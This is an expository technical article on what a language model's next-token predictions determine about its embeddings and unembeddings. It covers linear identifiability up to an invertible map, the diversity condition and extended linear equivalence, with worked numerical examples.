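# What next-token predictions reveal about a language model's embeddings and unembeddings

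## How a next-token predictor represents text, and what "identifiable" means

Given a piece of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model represents the text as a vector, or list of numbers. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the probabilities depend only on the dot products of the text's vector with the tokens' vectors. Researchers examine these vectors to find out what a model has learned. But different sets of vectors can produce the same probabilities, so the predictions determine only some facts about the vectors. Statisticians call a fact about a model identifiable if the model's observable behaviour determines it.

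### From a text to a probability

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 of being the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, we draw a token at random according to these probabilities, append it, and run the model again on the longer text.

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains step by step how transformers work. A tokeniser first replaces each token in the text with its index in the vocabulary. Each index selects a row of d numbers from a table, where d is the width of the model. In the simplest design, the model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

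A stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weighted sum of information from that position and the earlier ones, so "thanks" can affect the vector at "for". A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Each block adds its results to the vectors it received, so the width stays at d. After the last block, a layer norm rescales the vectors once more. The vector at the final position then represents the whole text x and is called the embedding of x, written f(x).

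The output layer holds another vector for each token y, the unembedding g(y). Taking the dot product of f(x) and g(y), which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results, gives a single score for that token, its logit. A function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary.

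The exponential makes every score positive, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero. Dividing by Z(x) makes the scores add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, multiplies the numerator and denominator by e⁵, which leaves the fraction unchanged.

Suppose a toy model has d = 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, with f("So long and thanks for") = (2, 1) and unembeddings (1, 0) for "all", (0, 1) for "the" and (−1, 0) for "of". The logits are then 2, 1 and −2. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14, which sum to 10.24, so the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.

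Transformers have this form because their last layer is linear. That layer multiplies the final vector h by a matrix W with one row per token, then adds a bias b, a constant for each token. The row of W for token y serves as g(y). *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows how to absorb the bias by adding one dimension. If we put a 1 in front of h and each token's bias in front of its row of W, the dot product of the two longer vectors is the original dot product plus the bias. The function f contains all the nonlinear computation before the softmax, including all the attention.

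*Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) gave this formula before the transformer existed, for networks built from LSTMs, a recurrent design that processes a text one word at a time. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that the same formula covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers. In each case f is the network that computes the representation, and in the language models g is a look-up table. A theorem that relies only on the formula therefore holds for all of these systems, whatever happens in their lower layers.

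### Three kinds of vector called "embeddings"

The literature uses the word "embedding" for three different objects, and claims about one of them do not automatically carry over to another.

| | Input embedding | Embedding, f(x) | Unembedding, g(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents | One token | A whole text | One token |
| Where it sits | Table at the bottom of the network | Result of the computation just before the output layer | Table in the output layer |
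| Varies with context? | No | Yes | No |
| Other names | Token embedding, static embedding | Contextual embedding, last hidden state | Output embedding |

The token "it" has the same input embedding in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin contrast two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road, one ending "because it was too tired" and the other "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. A left-to-right model that has processed the text only as far as "it" has the same f(x) in both cases, because the two texts are identical up to that point. After the last word, the texts differ, so their embeddings generally differ too. The model uses the unembedding of "it" to score "it" as a possible next token, not to represent either sentence.

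"Contextual embedding" is a loose term, because a transformer computes a context-dependent vector at every position in every layer. In the formula, f(x) is only the last of these vectors, the one multiplied directly with the unembeddings.

Many models use a single table for both input embeddings and unembeddings, a practice called weight tying. Press and Wolf recommended it after tests on LSTM models. In their small network, tying cut the number of trainable values from 4.65 million to 2.65 million, and perplexity on test text fell from 114.5 to 112.4. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the words that follow, so lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin describe tying as the more common choice, which is accurate for small models. *Kronecker Embeddings*, a 2026 paper on an alternative input layer, lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as examples of tied models.

 

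Larger models mostly keep separate embedding and unembedding tables. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Qwen3 family ties the two tables in models of up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion upwards, and that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 also separate them. Tying saves a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. In Pythia, a family of research models with separate tables, the two tables hold about 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

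When the two tables are untied, training makes them different. Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the input embeddings of an untied OLMo-1B to its unembeddings. Even after this fitting, the average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors was only 0.574, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. They also compared a tied OLMo-1B with the untied one and found that the shared table resembled the untied model's unembeddings (0.719) more than its input embeddings (0.525). The two models were trained on different versions of the dataset, so some of the mismatch may come from the data, but Press and Wolf had already found that the shared table in LSTMs was also more like the unembeddings. Their explanation was that each prediction adjusts the unembedding of every token in the vocabulary, but the input embeddings only of tokens that occur in the text.

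Tying does not change the formula for p(y|x), which contains f and g but no input table. Input embeddings affect the predictions only through f, and inferring anything about them from the outputs is a separate problem.

### What identifiability means

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions, that is, if p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′. For example, the model of a coin toss with an unknown probability of heads is identifiable because each probability gives a different distribution of outcomes. Identifiability concerns whether unlimited data could determine θ, not how much one can learn from a limited sample.

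Suppose an instrument measures the product ab with random error of a known size, and we want to know a and b. With enough readings, we can learn that the product is 6, but we can never tell from them whether the factors are 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3, because all these pairs give the same distribution of readings. So the pair (a, b) is not identifiable.

The readings still constrain the pair. If two pairs have the same nonzero product, then a′ = ca and b′ = b/c for some number c. Statisticians call such a pair identifiable up to rescaling. More generally, Marconato and colleagues define a model as identifiable up to an equivalence relation ~ if p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ ~ θ′. An equivalence relation holds between each thing and itself, works in both directions, and carries along chains, so that if θ ~ θ′ and θ′ ~ θ″, then θ ~ θ″. How informative an identifiability result is depends on the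 relation. For example, every model is identifiable up to the relation that counts all parameters as equivalent, so that result gives no information about the parameters.

In the example the relation is exact, because rescaled pairs also always have the same product. All pairs with product 6 form an equivalence class, which is a set of parameter values that no observation can distinguish. Some statements, such as "a and b have the same sign", are true of every pair in the class. But "a is larger than b" is true of (3, 2) and false of (2, 3), so someone working with (3, 2) could verify it without learning anything about the instrument.

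A product of 0 is an exception. The pairs (0, 5) and (3, 0) both have product 0, but no c turns one into the other, because the 5 and the 3 don't affect the readings and can be anything. The counterpart in language models is any direction of the vectors that never affects a prediction.

### The question for language models

A neural network's weights are not identifiable. Roeder and colleagues point out that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. They therefore ask about the functions f and g instead of the weights behind them. Two models count as having equal predictions if they give the same probability to every token after every text; agreeing on the most likely token is not enough.

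Even f and g are not fully identifiable. In the toy model, we can double the first coordinate of every embedding and halve the first coordinate of every unembedding without changing any prediction. The text's vector goes from (2, 1) to (4, 1), and the unembeddings become (0.5, 0) for "all", (0, 1) for "the" and (−0.5, 0) for "of". The logits are still 2, 1 and −2, and the doubling and halving cancel for any other text too. But the distances between unembeddings change. The distance from "all" to "the" falls from 1.41 to 1.12, while the distance from "all" to "of" falls from 2 to 1, so the nearest neighbour of "all" changes from "the" to "of".

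A few terms from linear algebra make it possible to say how far such changes can go:

- A matrix A turns a vector v into a new vector Av, each of whose coordinates is a weighted sum of the coordinates of v.
- A square matrix is invertible if another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect; doubling the first coordinate is invertible, and setting it to zero is not.
- The transpose Aᵀ has the rows of A as its columns, and it lets one move a matrix from one side of a dot product to the other: (Av)·w = v·(Aᵀw).
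- The span of a set of vectors is everything one can reach by scaling them and adding them together, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) span only a line, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane.
- The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the span of its columns, and a d × d matrix is invertible exactly when its rank is d.

Instead of doubling the embeddings in the toy model, we could multiply them by any invertible matrix and keep the same predictions by changing the unembeddings to compensate. Roeder and colleagues proved that, if the vectors are varied enough, the embeddings of two models with the same predictions can differ only by an invertible linear map.

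This matters for interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks work by examining their internals. Many of its findings are geometric. In a well-known example, which Marconato and colleagues open with, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". They ask whether a pattern like this, found in one model, must appear in every model with the same predictions. If so, the pattern follows from the predictions themselves. Otherwise, it depends on the coordinates that one training run happened to produce, as the nearest neighbour of "all" does. It may still be a true and useful description of that network, and it may even recur across training runs because training favours certain coordinates. But the explanation would then have to come from the training process, since a model could make the same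 predictions without the pattern.

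## Why equal predictions force representations to agree up to a linear map

If two models of the same width make the same predictions and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible matrix relates their embeddings, and a matching matrix plus a constant vector relates their unembeddings. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. We start with the easier direction, that transforming the embeddings and unembeddings in this way never affects a prediction.

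### Changes that leave every prediction the same

Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any vector c with d coordinates. Replace every embedding f(x) by Af(x), and every unembedding g(y) by A⁻ᵀg(y) + c, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. The new logit of token y after text x is

(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y) + c) = f(x)·(AᵀA⁻ᵀg(y)) + (Af(x))·c = f(x)·g(y) + (Af(x))·c.

Moving A to the other side of the dot product turns it into Aᵀ, which cancels A⁻ᵀ. The new logit is therefore the old logit plus (Af(x))·c. This extra term depends on the text x but not on the token, so it shifts all the logits after x by the same amount, and the softmax gives the same probabilities as before.

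The matrix has d² entries and the vector has d, so there are d² + d numbers to choose, or about 16.8 million for a model of width 4,096. Almost any choice works, because a matrix with randomly chosen entries is practically certain to be invertible.

This count treats f and g as arbitrary functions. A particular architecture may be unable to produce some of the alternatives, for instance because its final layer norm restricts the lengths of the embeddings.

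A model with d = 2, four tokens and two texts is small enough to check by hand. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it adds a vector's second coordinate to its first. Then A⁻ᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and it subtracts the first coordinate from the second. With c = 0, the vectors change as follows:

| | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| f(x₁) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
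| f(x₂) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| g(man) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| g(woman) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| g(king) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| g(queen) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

In the original model, the logit of "woman" after x₁ is 1×1 + 2×0 = 1. In the transformed model it is 3×1 + 2×(−1) = 1. The other logits agree too, so both models have this output:

| Token | Logit after x₁ | Probability after x₁ | Logit after x₂ | Probability after x₂ |
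|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.087 |
| woman | 1 | 0.087 | 2 | 0.644 |
| king | 2 | 0.237 | −1 | 0.032 |
| queen | 3 | 0.644 | 1 | 0.237 |

Adding c = (1, 0) to each unembedding of the transformed model changes the logits after x₁ to 3, 4, 5 and 6, and those after x₂ to 1, 3, 0 and 2. This raises every logit after x₁ by 3 and every logit after x₂ by 1, so the probabilities are still those in the table.

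### Why no other change is possible

Let (f, g) and (f′, g′) be two models of width d with equal predictions. Roeder and colleagues prove the result by comparing the probabilities of pairs of tokens. The simplest choice is to use the same reference token y₀, the pivot, in every pair.

**Cancel Z.** Dividing p(y|x) by p(y₀|x) removes Z(x), which appears in both. Taking the logarithm then gives

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·g(y) − f(x)·g(y₀) = f(x)·g₀(y),

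where g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀) is the shifted unembedding of y. Both models have the same probabilities and therefore the same ratios, so f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every text and every token.

**Stack d equations.** For a single token, this equation equates one weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x) with one weighted sum of the coordinates of f′(x). That is too little to determine a whole vector, so we choose d tokens. Let L be the matrix whose columns are their shifted unembeddings in the first model, and L′ the corresponding matrix for the second model. The d equations together are

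Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).

**Invert.** If L is invertible, we can solve for f(x):

f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x) = Af′(x), with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ.

The matrices L and L′ do not depend on x, so the same A works for every text. Because f(x) affects the predictions only through dot products, the outputs of f and f′ are related linearly even if the networks that compute them are deep, nonlinear and quite different from each other.

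To show that A is invertible, we choose d texts whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Let N be the matrix with these embeddings as its columns, and let N′ be the matrix of the second model's embeddings of the same texts. Then N = AN′. The rank of a product is at most the rank of each factor, and N has rank d, so A and N′ must both have rank d, which makes A invertible.

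**Solving for the unembeddings.** Substituting Af′(x) for f(x) in the equation from the first step gives f′(x)·(Aᵀg₀(y) − g₀′(y)) = 0 for every text x. Since N′ has rank d, the embeddings f′(x) span the whole space, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them. Therefore Aᵀg₀(y) = g₀′(y), which gives g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y).

We can apply the formula to the four-token example, with the transformed model as (f, g) and the original as (f′, g′). Take "man" as the pivot and "woman" and "king" as the other two tokens. The columns of L′ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the columns of L are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Because L′ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to A = L⁻ᵀ, which has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). This is the matrix we started from.

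The last line of Roeder and colleagues' published proof omits a transpose from the line before it. The theorem still holds, since the transpose of an invertible matrix is also invertible, but computing A from two models' unembeddings requires the transpose. Without it, the matrix in the example would have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and would send f′(x₁) = (1, 2) to (1, 3) instead of (3, 2).

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) state the theorem in both directions in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. If two models have the same tokens and the same width d, and one of them is varied enough, then their predictions are equal if and only if f(x) = Af′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y) for some invertible matrix A. This relation is called linear equivalence. The models can have different architectures and different numbers of layers.

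*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) restates the result as a claim about training. "Perfect optimization" on infinite data would produce the same last-layer representations every time, up to an unknown linear map. This also assumes that models of this form can reproduce the true distribution of the data exactly. Marconato and colleagues note that models may be unable to do this, because a fixed width limits which distributions they can represent, and because the softmax never assigns a probability of zero, although some token sequences may never occur in real text. The theorem itself requires only that the two models make equal predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct.

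### The diversity condition

The precise version of "varied enough" is called the diversity condition. A model of width d satisfies it if its embeddings and its shifted unembeddings each span the whole d-dimensional space. The choice of pivot doesn't matter, because the differences from one token's unembedding span the same space as the differences from any other's.

The proof uses the condition on the unembeddings to invert L. If the shifted unembeddings did not span the space, f(x) could move in some direction without affecting any probability. The proof uses the condition on the embeddings to show that A is invertible and to solve for the unembeddings. If that condition failed, the unembeddings could differ in a direction orthogonal to every text's embedding. In either case, the parts of the representations that don't affect the predictions can differ between models in ways that no linear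 map captures.

At least d + 1 tokens are necessary, because it takes d vectors to span d dimensions and the shifted unembedding of the pivot is always zero. In the example, "man", "woman" and "king" are enough. With only "man" and "woman", the single log-ratio after x₁ would be (1, 2)·(1, 0) = 1. It depends only on the first coordinate of the embedding, so the second coordinate could be anything.

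Language models have far more tokens than the condition requires. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its width is at most in the thousands. But a classifier can have too few classes. One that sorts images into 10 classes can satisfy the condition only if its last representation has at most nine dimensions.

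Having enough tokens does not guarantee diversity, because 50,000 vectors could all lie in the same plane. Roeder and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely in a neural network, because training starts from random weights and the probability that d random difference vectors are linearly dependent is zero. This is a good reason to expect that the unembeddings span the space in the strict mathematical sense. But a trained model can satisfy this condition and still have directions with so little influence that a tiny error in the probabilities would hide them.

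Roeder and colleagues assumed that both models were diverse, but Marconato and colleagues showed that only one needs to be if the models have the same width. The entries of the d × d matrix LᵀN are log-ratios of probabilities, so the other model must have the same matrix, L′ᵀN′. If the first model is diverse, we can choose tokens and texts for which LᵀN has rank d. Then L′ and N′ must also have rank d, so the second model is diverse too. In the example, the rows of this matrix are (1, 2) for "woman" and (2, −1) for "king". Neither is a multiple of the other, so the matrix has rank 2, and every two-dimensional model with these predictions is diverse. A three-dimensional model with the same predictions may not be diverse, because its third coordinate might have no effect on the output.

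The proof doesn't specify which pivot and which d tokens to use, but the 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues proves that every choice it allows gives the same matrix A. For example, using "queen" as the pivot and "man" and "king" as the other tokens again gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The matrix is the same because any two candidates for A must both turn f′(x) into f(x) for every text x, and the vectors f′(x) span the whole space. Two matrices that agree on such vectors are identical.

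The theorem is a strong constraint even though A has 16.8 million free entries. If two models of width 4,096 make equal predictions, comparing their embeddings of 4,096 suitable texts determines A completely, and the same A must then fit every other text.

### Shifts and output biases

The predictions determine only differences between unembeddings. If we undo the shift in g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀg₀′(y), we get

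g(y) = A⁻ᵀg′(y) + c, with c = g(y₀) − A⁻ᵀg′(y₀),

and nothing restricts c. The origin of the unembedding space is therefore arbitrary. In the example, "man" sits at (0, 0) only because we put it there.

Researchers remove this freedom by convention. They can subtract the pivot's unembedding from all the others, as in the proof, or subtract the average unembedding, as Nielsen and colleagues do in the 2026 paper. Subtracting the average makes the logits after each text add up to zero. In the example's original model, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the logits after x₁ become −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

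Roeder and colleagues overlooked the shift. They state that if two models make equal predictions, their unembeddings differ only by an invertible matrix, g(y) = Bg′(y). Adding (1, 0) to every unembedding is a counterexample, because it moves "man" away from (0, 0), and a matrix always maps (0, 0) to itself. Their proof puts a 1 in front of each unembedding, derives a linear relation between the longer vectors, and then deletes the row and column that belong to the 1. The deleted column contains the shift, which both papers by Nielsen and colleagues keep in their proofs as a vector b. The error does not affect the result for the embeddings.

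Embeddings can't be shifted this way in a model without biases. Adding (1, 0) to every embedding of the original model would raise the logits of "woman" and "queen" by 1 and leave those of "man" and "king" unchanged, so the probabilities would change.

An output bias makes a difference here. Suppose the logit is h(x)·w(y) + b(y), where h(x) is the network's final vector, w(y) is the token's row in the output matrix and b(y) is its bias. If we add a vector s to every h(x), the logit of y rises by s·w(y). We can cancel this by lowering b(y) by the same amount. So the predictions of such a model determine h(x) only up to an invertible linear map plus a shift:

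h(x) = Ah′(x) + s.

By the theorem, there is no further freedom. As before, we can absorb the bias by writing f(x) = (1, h(x)) and g(y) = (b(y), w(y)), which turns the model into one of width d + 1 without a bias. If this wider model is diverse, some invertible matrix M satisfies (1, h(x)) = M(1, h′(x)) for every text x. Both vectors begin with 1, so the first row of M must be (1, 0, …, 0). In the other d rows, the first column is s and the remaining d columns form A, so h(x) = A h′(x) + s.

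Because the width is now d + 1, diversity requires at least d + 2 tokens. The exact wording of the diversity condition now matters too. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues requires that the differences f(x) − f(x₀) between embeddings span the space. With an absorbed bias they cannot, because the first coordinate of every difference is 1 − 1 = 0. The 2026 paper and Marconato and colleagues require only that the embeddings themselves span the space, which is possible with a bias.

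In practice, a comparison of two models with output biases should allow for the shift, for example by first subtracting each model's average embedding.

### Where the theorem came from

The argument comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent signals from their mixtures. A classic application is separating the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones. ICA can recover the signals under fairly general conditions when the mixing is linear, but it needs further information, such as the order of the samples in time, when the mixing is nonlinear.

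Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used that order by cutting a time series into segments and training a neural network to tell which segment each data point came from. The network ended in a softmax with biases, and they set one segment's weights to zero to make it the pivot. They assumed that the distribution of each hidden signal varied between segments in a particular way. They proved that, with unlimited data and ideal training, the network's last hidden layer matches a fixed function of the hidden signals up to an invertible matrix and a constant vector.

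Their theorem already contained a version of the diversity condition. The parameters that describe how the signals vary, measured relative to the first segment, had to form a full-rank matrix. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) replaced the time segments with any additional observed variable, such as a class label. Its "Assumption of Variability" requires 2n + 1 values of this variable for n signals, so that 2n differences from a reference value can be linearly independent. The reference value plays the same role as the pivot token.

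These papers compare a trained network with the true hidden signals. For text, nobody knows what the true signals would be, or whether they exist. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) avoids needing them by comparing two trained models with each other. Its model also takes the dot product of f(x) and g(y), and its proof follows the same steps of subtracting a reference equation, stacking the results and inverting. However, the model gives the probability of x given y, so Z depends on y and does not cancel when one compares different values of y. This leaves a constant vector in the result for f, f(x) = Af′(x) + c. A language model divides by a sum over tokens, so the constant vector appears in the result for g instead.

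Roeder and colleagues worked at the same time as Khemakhem and colleagues, and Diederik Kingma was an author of both papers. Roeder and colleagues describe their proof as straightforward and credit the ICA literature for the approach. Their contribution was to apply it to the models people were using for text and images. The main theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues assumes that f is differentiable, but Roeder and colleagues did not need this assumption, which makes sense for images or sound but not for sequences of tokens.

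Khemakhem and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the predictions determine each coordinate of f up to order, scale and shift. This result needs extra restrictions on the model, one of which is that the values of f are exactly the vectors with no negative coordinates. An invertible linear map that sends this set onto itself can only reorder and rescale the axes, not mix them. Ordinary language models have no such restriction, and A can mix their coordinates freely, so the predictions alone cannot distinguish an individual coordinate of an embedding from a mixture of coordinates.

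### Other models with the same form

Besides GPT-style models, Roeder and colleagues list several other systems that apply a softmax to dot products:

| Model | What f represents | What g represents |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a text model | A text with some tokens hidden | A candidate for a hidden token |
| Image classifier | An image | A class label |
| Contrastive predictive coding | Some patches of an image | A candidate for another patch |
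| QuickThought, a sentence model | A sentence | A candidate for a neighbouring sentence |
| N-pair metric learning | An item | A candidate for an item of the same kind |

In the last three, the candidates change from one case to the next, and Z is a sum over the current candidates only. The proof still works, because Z cancels whenever the two options in a ratio belong to the same candidate set. Roeder and colleagues exclude word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

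N-pair metric learning uses one network for both roles, so f = g. The same matrix A must then satisfy both f(x) = Af′(x) and, for differences between items, f₀(y) = A⁻ᵀf₀′(y). If these differences span the space, then A = A⁻ᵀ, which is true only of rotations and reflections. The model's predictions therefore determine the lengths of its vectors and the angles between them. Weight tying in a language model does not have this effect, because f and g remain separate functions.

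## Models with unused dimensions or different widths

If neither of two models is diverse, or if their widths differ, equal predictions no longer guarantee an invertible linear map between their embeddings. Marconato and colleagues proved a more general theorem that covers these cases. It relates the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions and does not constrain the rest.

### What goes wrong without diversity

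We can widen the four-token example from two dimensions to three by giving every unembedding the same third coordinate, say 7. Every shifted unembedding then has a third coordinate of 0. If a text's embedding has third coordinate t, every next-token logit rises by 7t, and the softmax cancels the rise. The third coordinate of f can therefore be any function of the text, such as its number of letters, without changing any prediction.

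Models P and Q both extend the example in this way. They have the same unembeddings, and their embeddings differ only in the third coordinate. Two new texts, x₃ and x₄, join x₁ and x₂:

| Text | Embedding in P | Embedding in Q |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| x₂ | (2, −1, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| x₃ | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 0) |
| x₄ | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, 3, 1) |

In P, f(x₄) = f(x₁) − f(x₂). Linear maps preserve differences, so a linear map that sends P's embeddings of x₁ and x₂ to Q's must send P's embedding of x₄ to (1, 2, 0) − (2, −1, 0) = (−1, 3, 0), but Q's embedding of x₄ is (−1, 3, 1). A linear map from Q to P fails in the same way on x₃, whose embedding is f(x₁) + f(x₂) in Q but not in P. So no linear map turns either model's embeddings into the other's, although the models give every token the same probability after every text.

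The unembeddings can also change without affecting predictions if the embeddings do not span the space. If every text's embedding had a third coordinate of 0, we could move the unembedding of "woman" 100 units away from that of "man" along the third axis and no prediction would change.

Marconato and colleagues give an example with a smooth distortion. Their model has width 2 and three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Relative to the first token, the shifted unembeddings are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which span only the vertical axis. After a text with embedding (f₁, f₂), the logits are f₁, f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so f₁ cancels. A second model keeps the unembeddings and f₂ but replaces f₁ with f₁ + 0.2 cos(40f₁/π). (The paper prints an undefined symbol, a₁, inside the cosine; it presumably stands for f₁.)

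Suppose three texts have the embeddings (0, 1), (0.247, 1) and (0.493, 1) in the first model. Since f₂ is 1 for all of them, both models give the tokens probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090 after each text. The cosine is 1, −1 and 1 at these points, so the second model's embeddings are (0.2, 1), (0.047, 1) and (0.693, 1). The second text's embedding is halfway between the other two in the first model, but in the second model its first coordinate is smaller than both of theirs. Linear maps send midpoints to midpoints, so no linear map can turn the first model's embeddings into the second's.

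### The parts that affect the predictions

Let F be the span of a model's embeddings and G the span of its shifted unembeddings. In a diverse model, both are the whole space. To describe other models, Marconato and colleagues use orthogonal projectors. The projector onto a subspace is a matrix that replaces each vector with the nearest vector in the subspace, like a shadow cast straight down onto a floor. The projector P_F leaves every embedding unchanged, because embeddings already lie in F, and P_G does the same for shifted unembeddings. We can therefore insert both into the dot product:

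f(x)·g₀(y) = f(x)ᵀ P_F P_G g₀(y).

Projecting every vector in G onto F gives a subspace M, and projecting every vector in F onto G gives a subspace N. (Here N is a subspace, not the matrix of embeddings from the previous section.) In symbols,

M = Im(P_F P_G) and N = ker(P_F P_G)^⊥,

where the image Im is the set of all outputs of a matrix, the kernel ker is the set of vectors that it sends to zero, and ⊥ stands for everything orthogonal to a set. The part of an embedding outside M is orthogonal to every shifted unembedding, so it adds nothing to any log-ratio. The part of a shifted unembedding outside N is likewise orthogonal to every embedding. This leaves

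f(x)·g₀(y) = P_M f(x) · P_N g₀(y).

M and N always have the same dimension, k, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. k equals the dimension of F minus the dimension of the part of F orthogonal to G, and it cannot exceed the width d.

Marconato and colleagues work through a three-dimensional case in which the embeddings span the first two axes and the shifted unembeddings span the first and third. P_F sets the third coordinate to zero, and P_G sets the second to zero. (The paper prints P_G as the projector onto the second and third axes, which does not match its own G.) Applying both leaves only the first coordinate, so M and N are both the first axis and k = 1. For example, if f(x) = (2, 9, 0) and g₀(y) = (3, 0, −5), the dot product is 2×3 = 6, and the 9 and the −5 have no effect on it.

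In this case M and N both equal the overlap of F and G. In other cases they can differ from the overlap and from each other, so the definition needs two subspaces. For example, if all embeddings in the plane lie on the horizontal axis and all shifted unembeddings lie on the diagonal through (1, 1), then M is the horizontal axis, N is the diagonal, and k = 1. The two lines meet only at zero, but the embedding (3, 0) and the shifted unembedding (2, 2) have a dot product of 6.

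### Extended linear equivalence

Let (f, g) be a model of width d and (f′, g′) a model of width d′, with subspaces M′ and N′. Marconato and colleagues call the models extended-linearly equivalent if M and M′ have the same dimension and there are two d × d′ matrices, A and B, such that for every text and token

P_M f(x) = A P_M′ f′(x) and P_N g₀(y) = B P_N′ g₀′(y).

A must also map M′ invertibly onto M, B must map N′ invertibly onto N, and AᵀB must equal P_M′P_N′. The last condition makes the two models' dot products agree. If both models are diverse and have the same width, all the projectors are the identity, so AᵀB = I and B = A⁻ᵀ. The definition then reduces to ordinary linear equivalence. The published definition calls A and B full-rank, but in the proof they have rank k, which can be smaller than both widths.

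As an example, we can compare model P, which has width 3, with the transformed two-dimensional model from the previous section. In P, M and N are both the plane of the first two axes. The narrower model is diverse, so M′ and N′ are its whole space. The definition holds with these matrices:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

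The matrix A maps the narrower model's embedding of x₁, (3, 2), to (1, 2, 0). The matrix B maps the narrower model's unembedding of "woman", (1, −1), to (1, 0, 0), which is the shifted unembedding of "woman" in P. The product AᵀB is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, as the definition requires.

Marconato and colleagues prove in Theorem 5, their main theorem, that two models of any widths make equal predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. The proof again cancels Z with a pivot and stacks the equations for several tokens. The stacked matrix may no longer be invertible, so they multiply by its pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix on its range and sends everything orthogonal to that range to zero. Together with the projectors, this gives a matrix A with P_M f(x) = A P_M′ f′(x).

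Swapping the models gives a second matrix that maps in the opposite direction. Since a linear map cannot increase the dimension of a space, M and M′ must have equal dimensions. Stacking the equations for several texts instead of tokens gives B, and a similar rank argument shows that B has rank k. Conversely, the condition on AᵀB makes all log-ratios agree. The probabilities then agree too, because they sum to 1.

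A diverse model's effective complexity equals its width, so two diverse models of different widths can never make exactly the same predictions. No model of width 2,048, however many layers it has, can exactly reproduce the predictions of a diverse model of width 4,096.

### Effective complexity as the rank of a table

Although the definition of k refers to f and g, the probabilities alone determine it. Make a table with a row for each text and a column for each token, and enter log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] in each cell. For P and Q, with "man" as the pivot, the table is:

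| | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| x₄ | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The "queen" column is the sum of the other two, which are not multiples of each other. The rank is therefore 2, even though P and Q have width 3.

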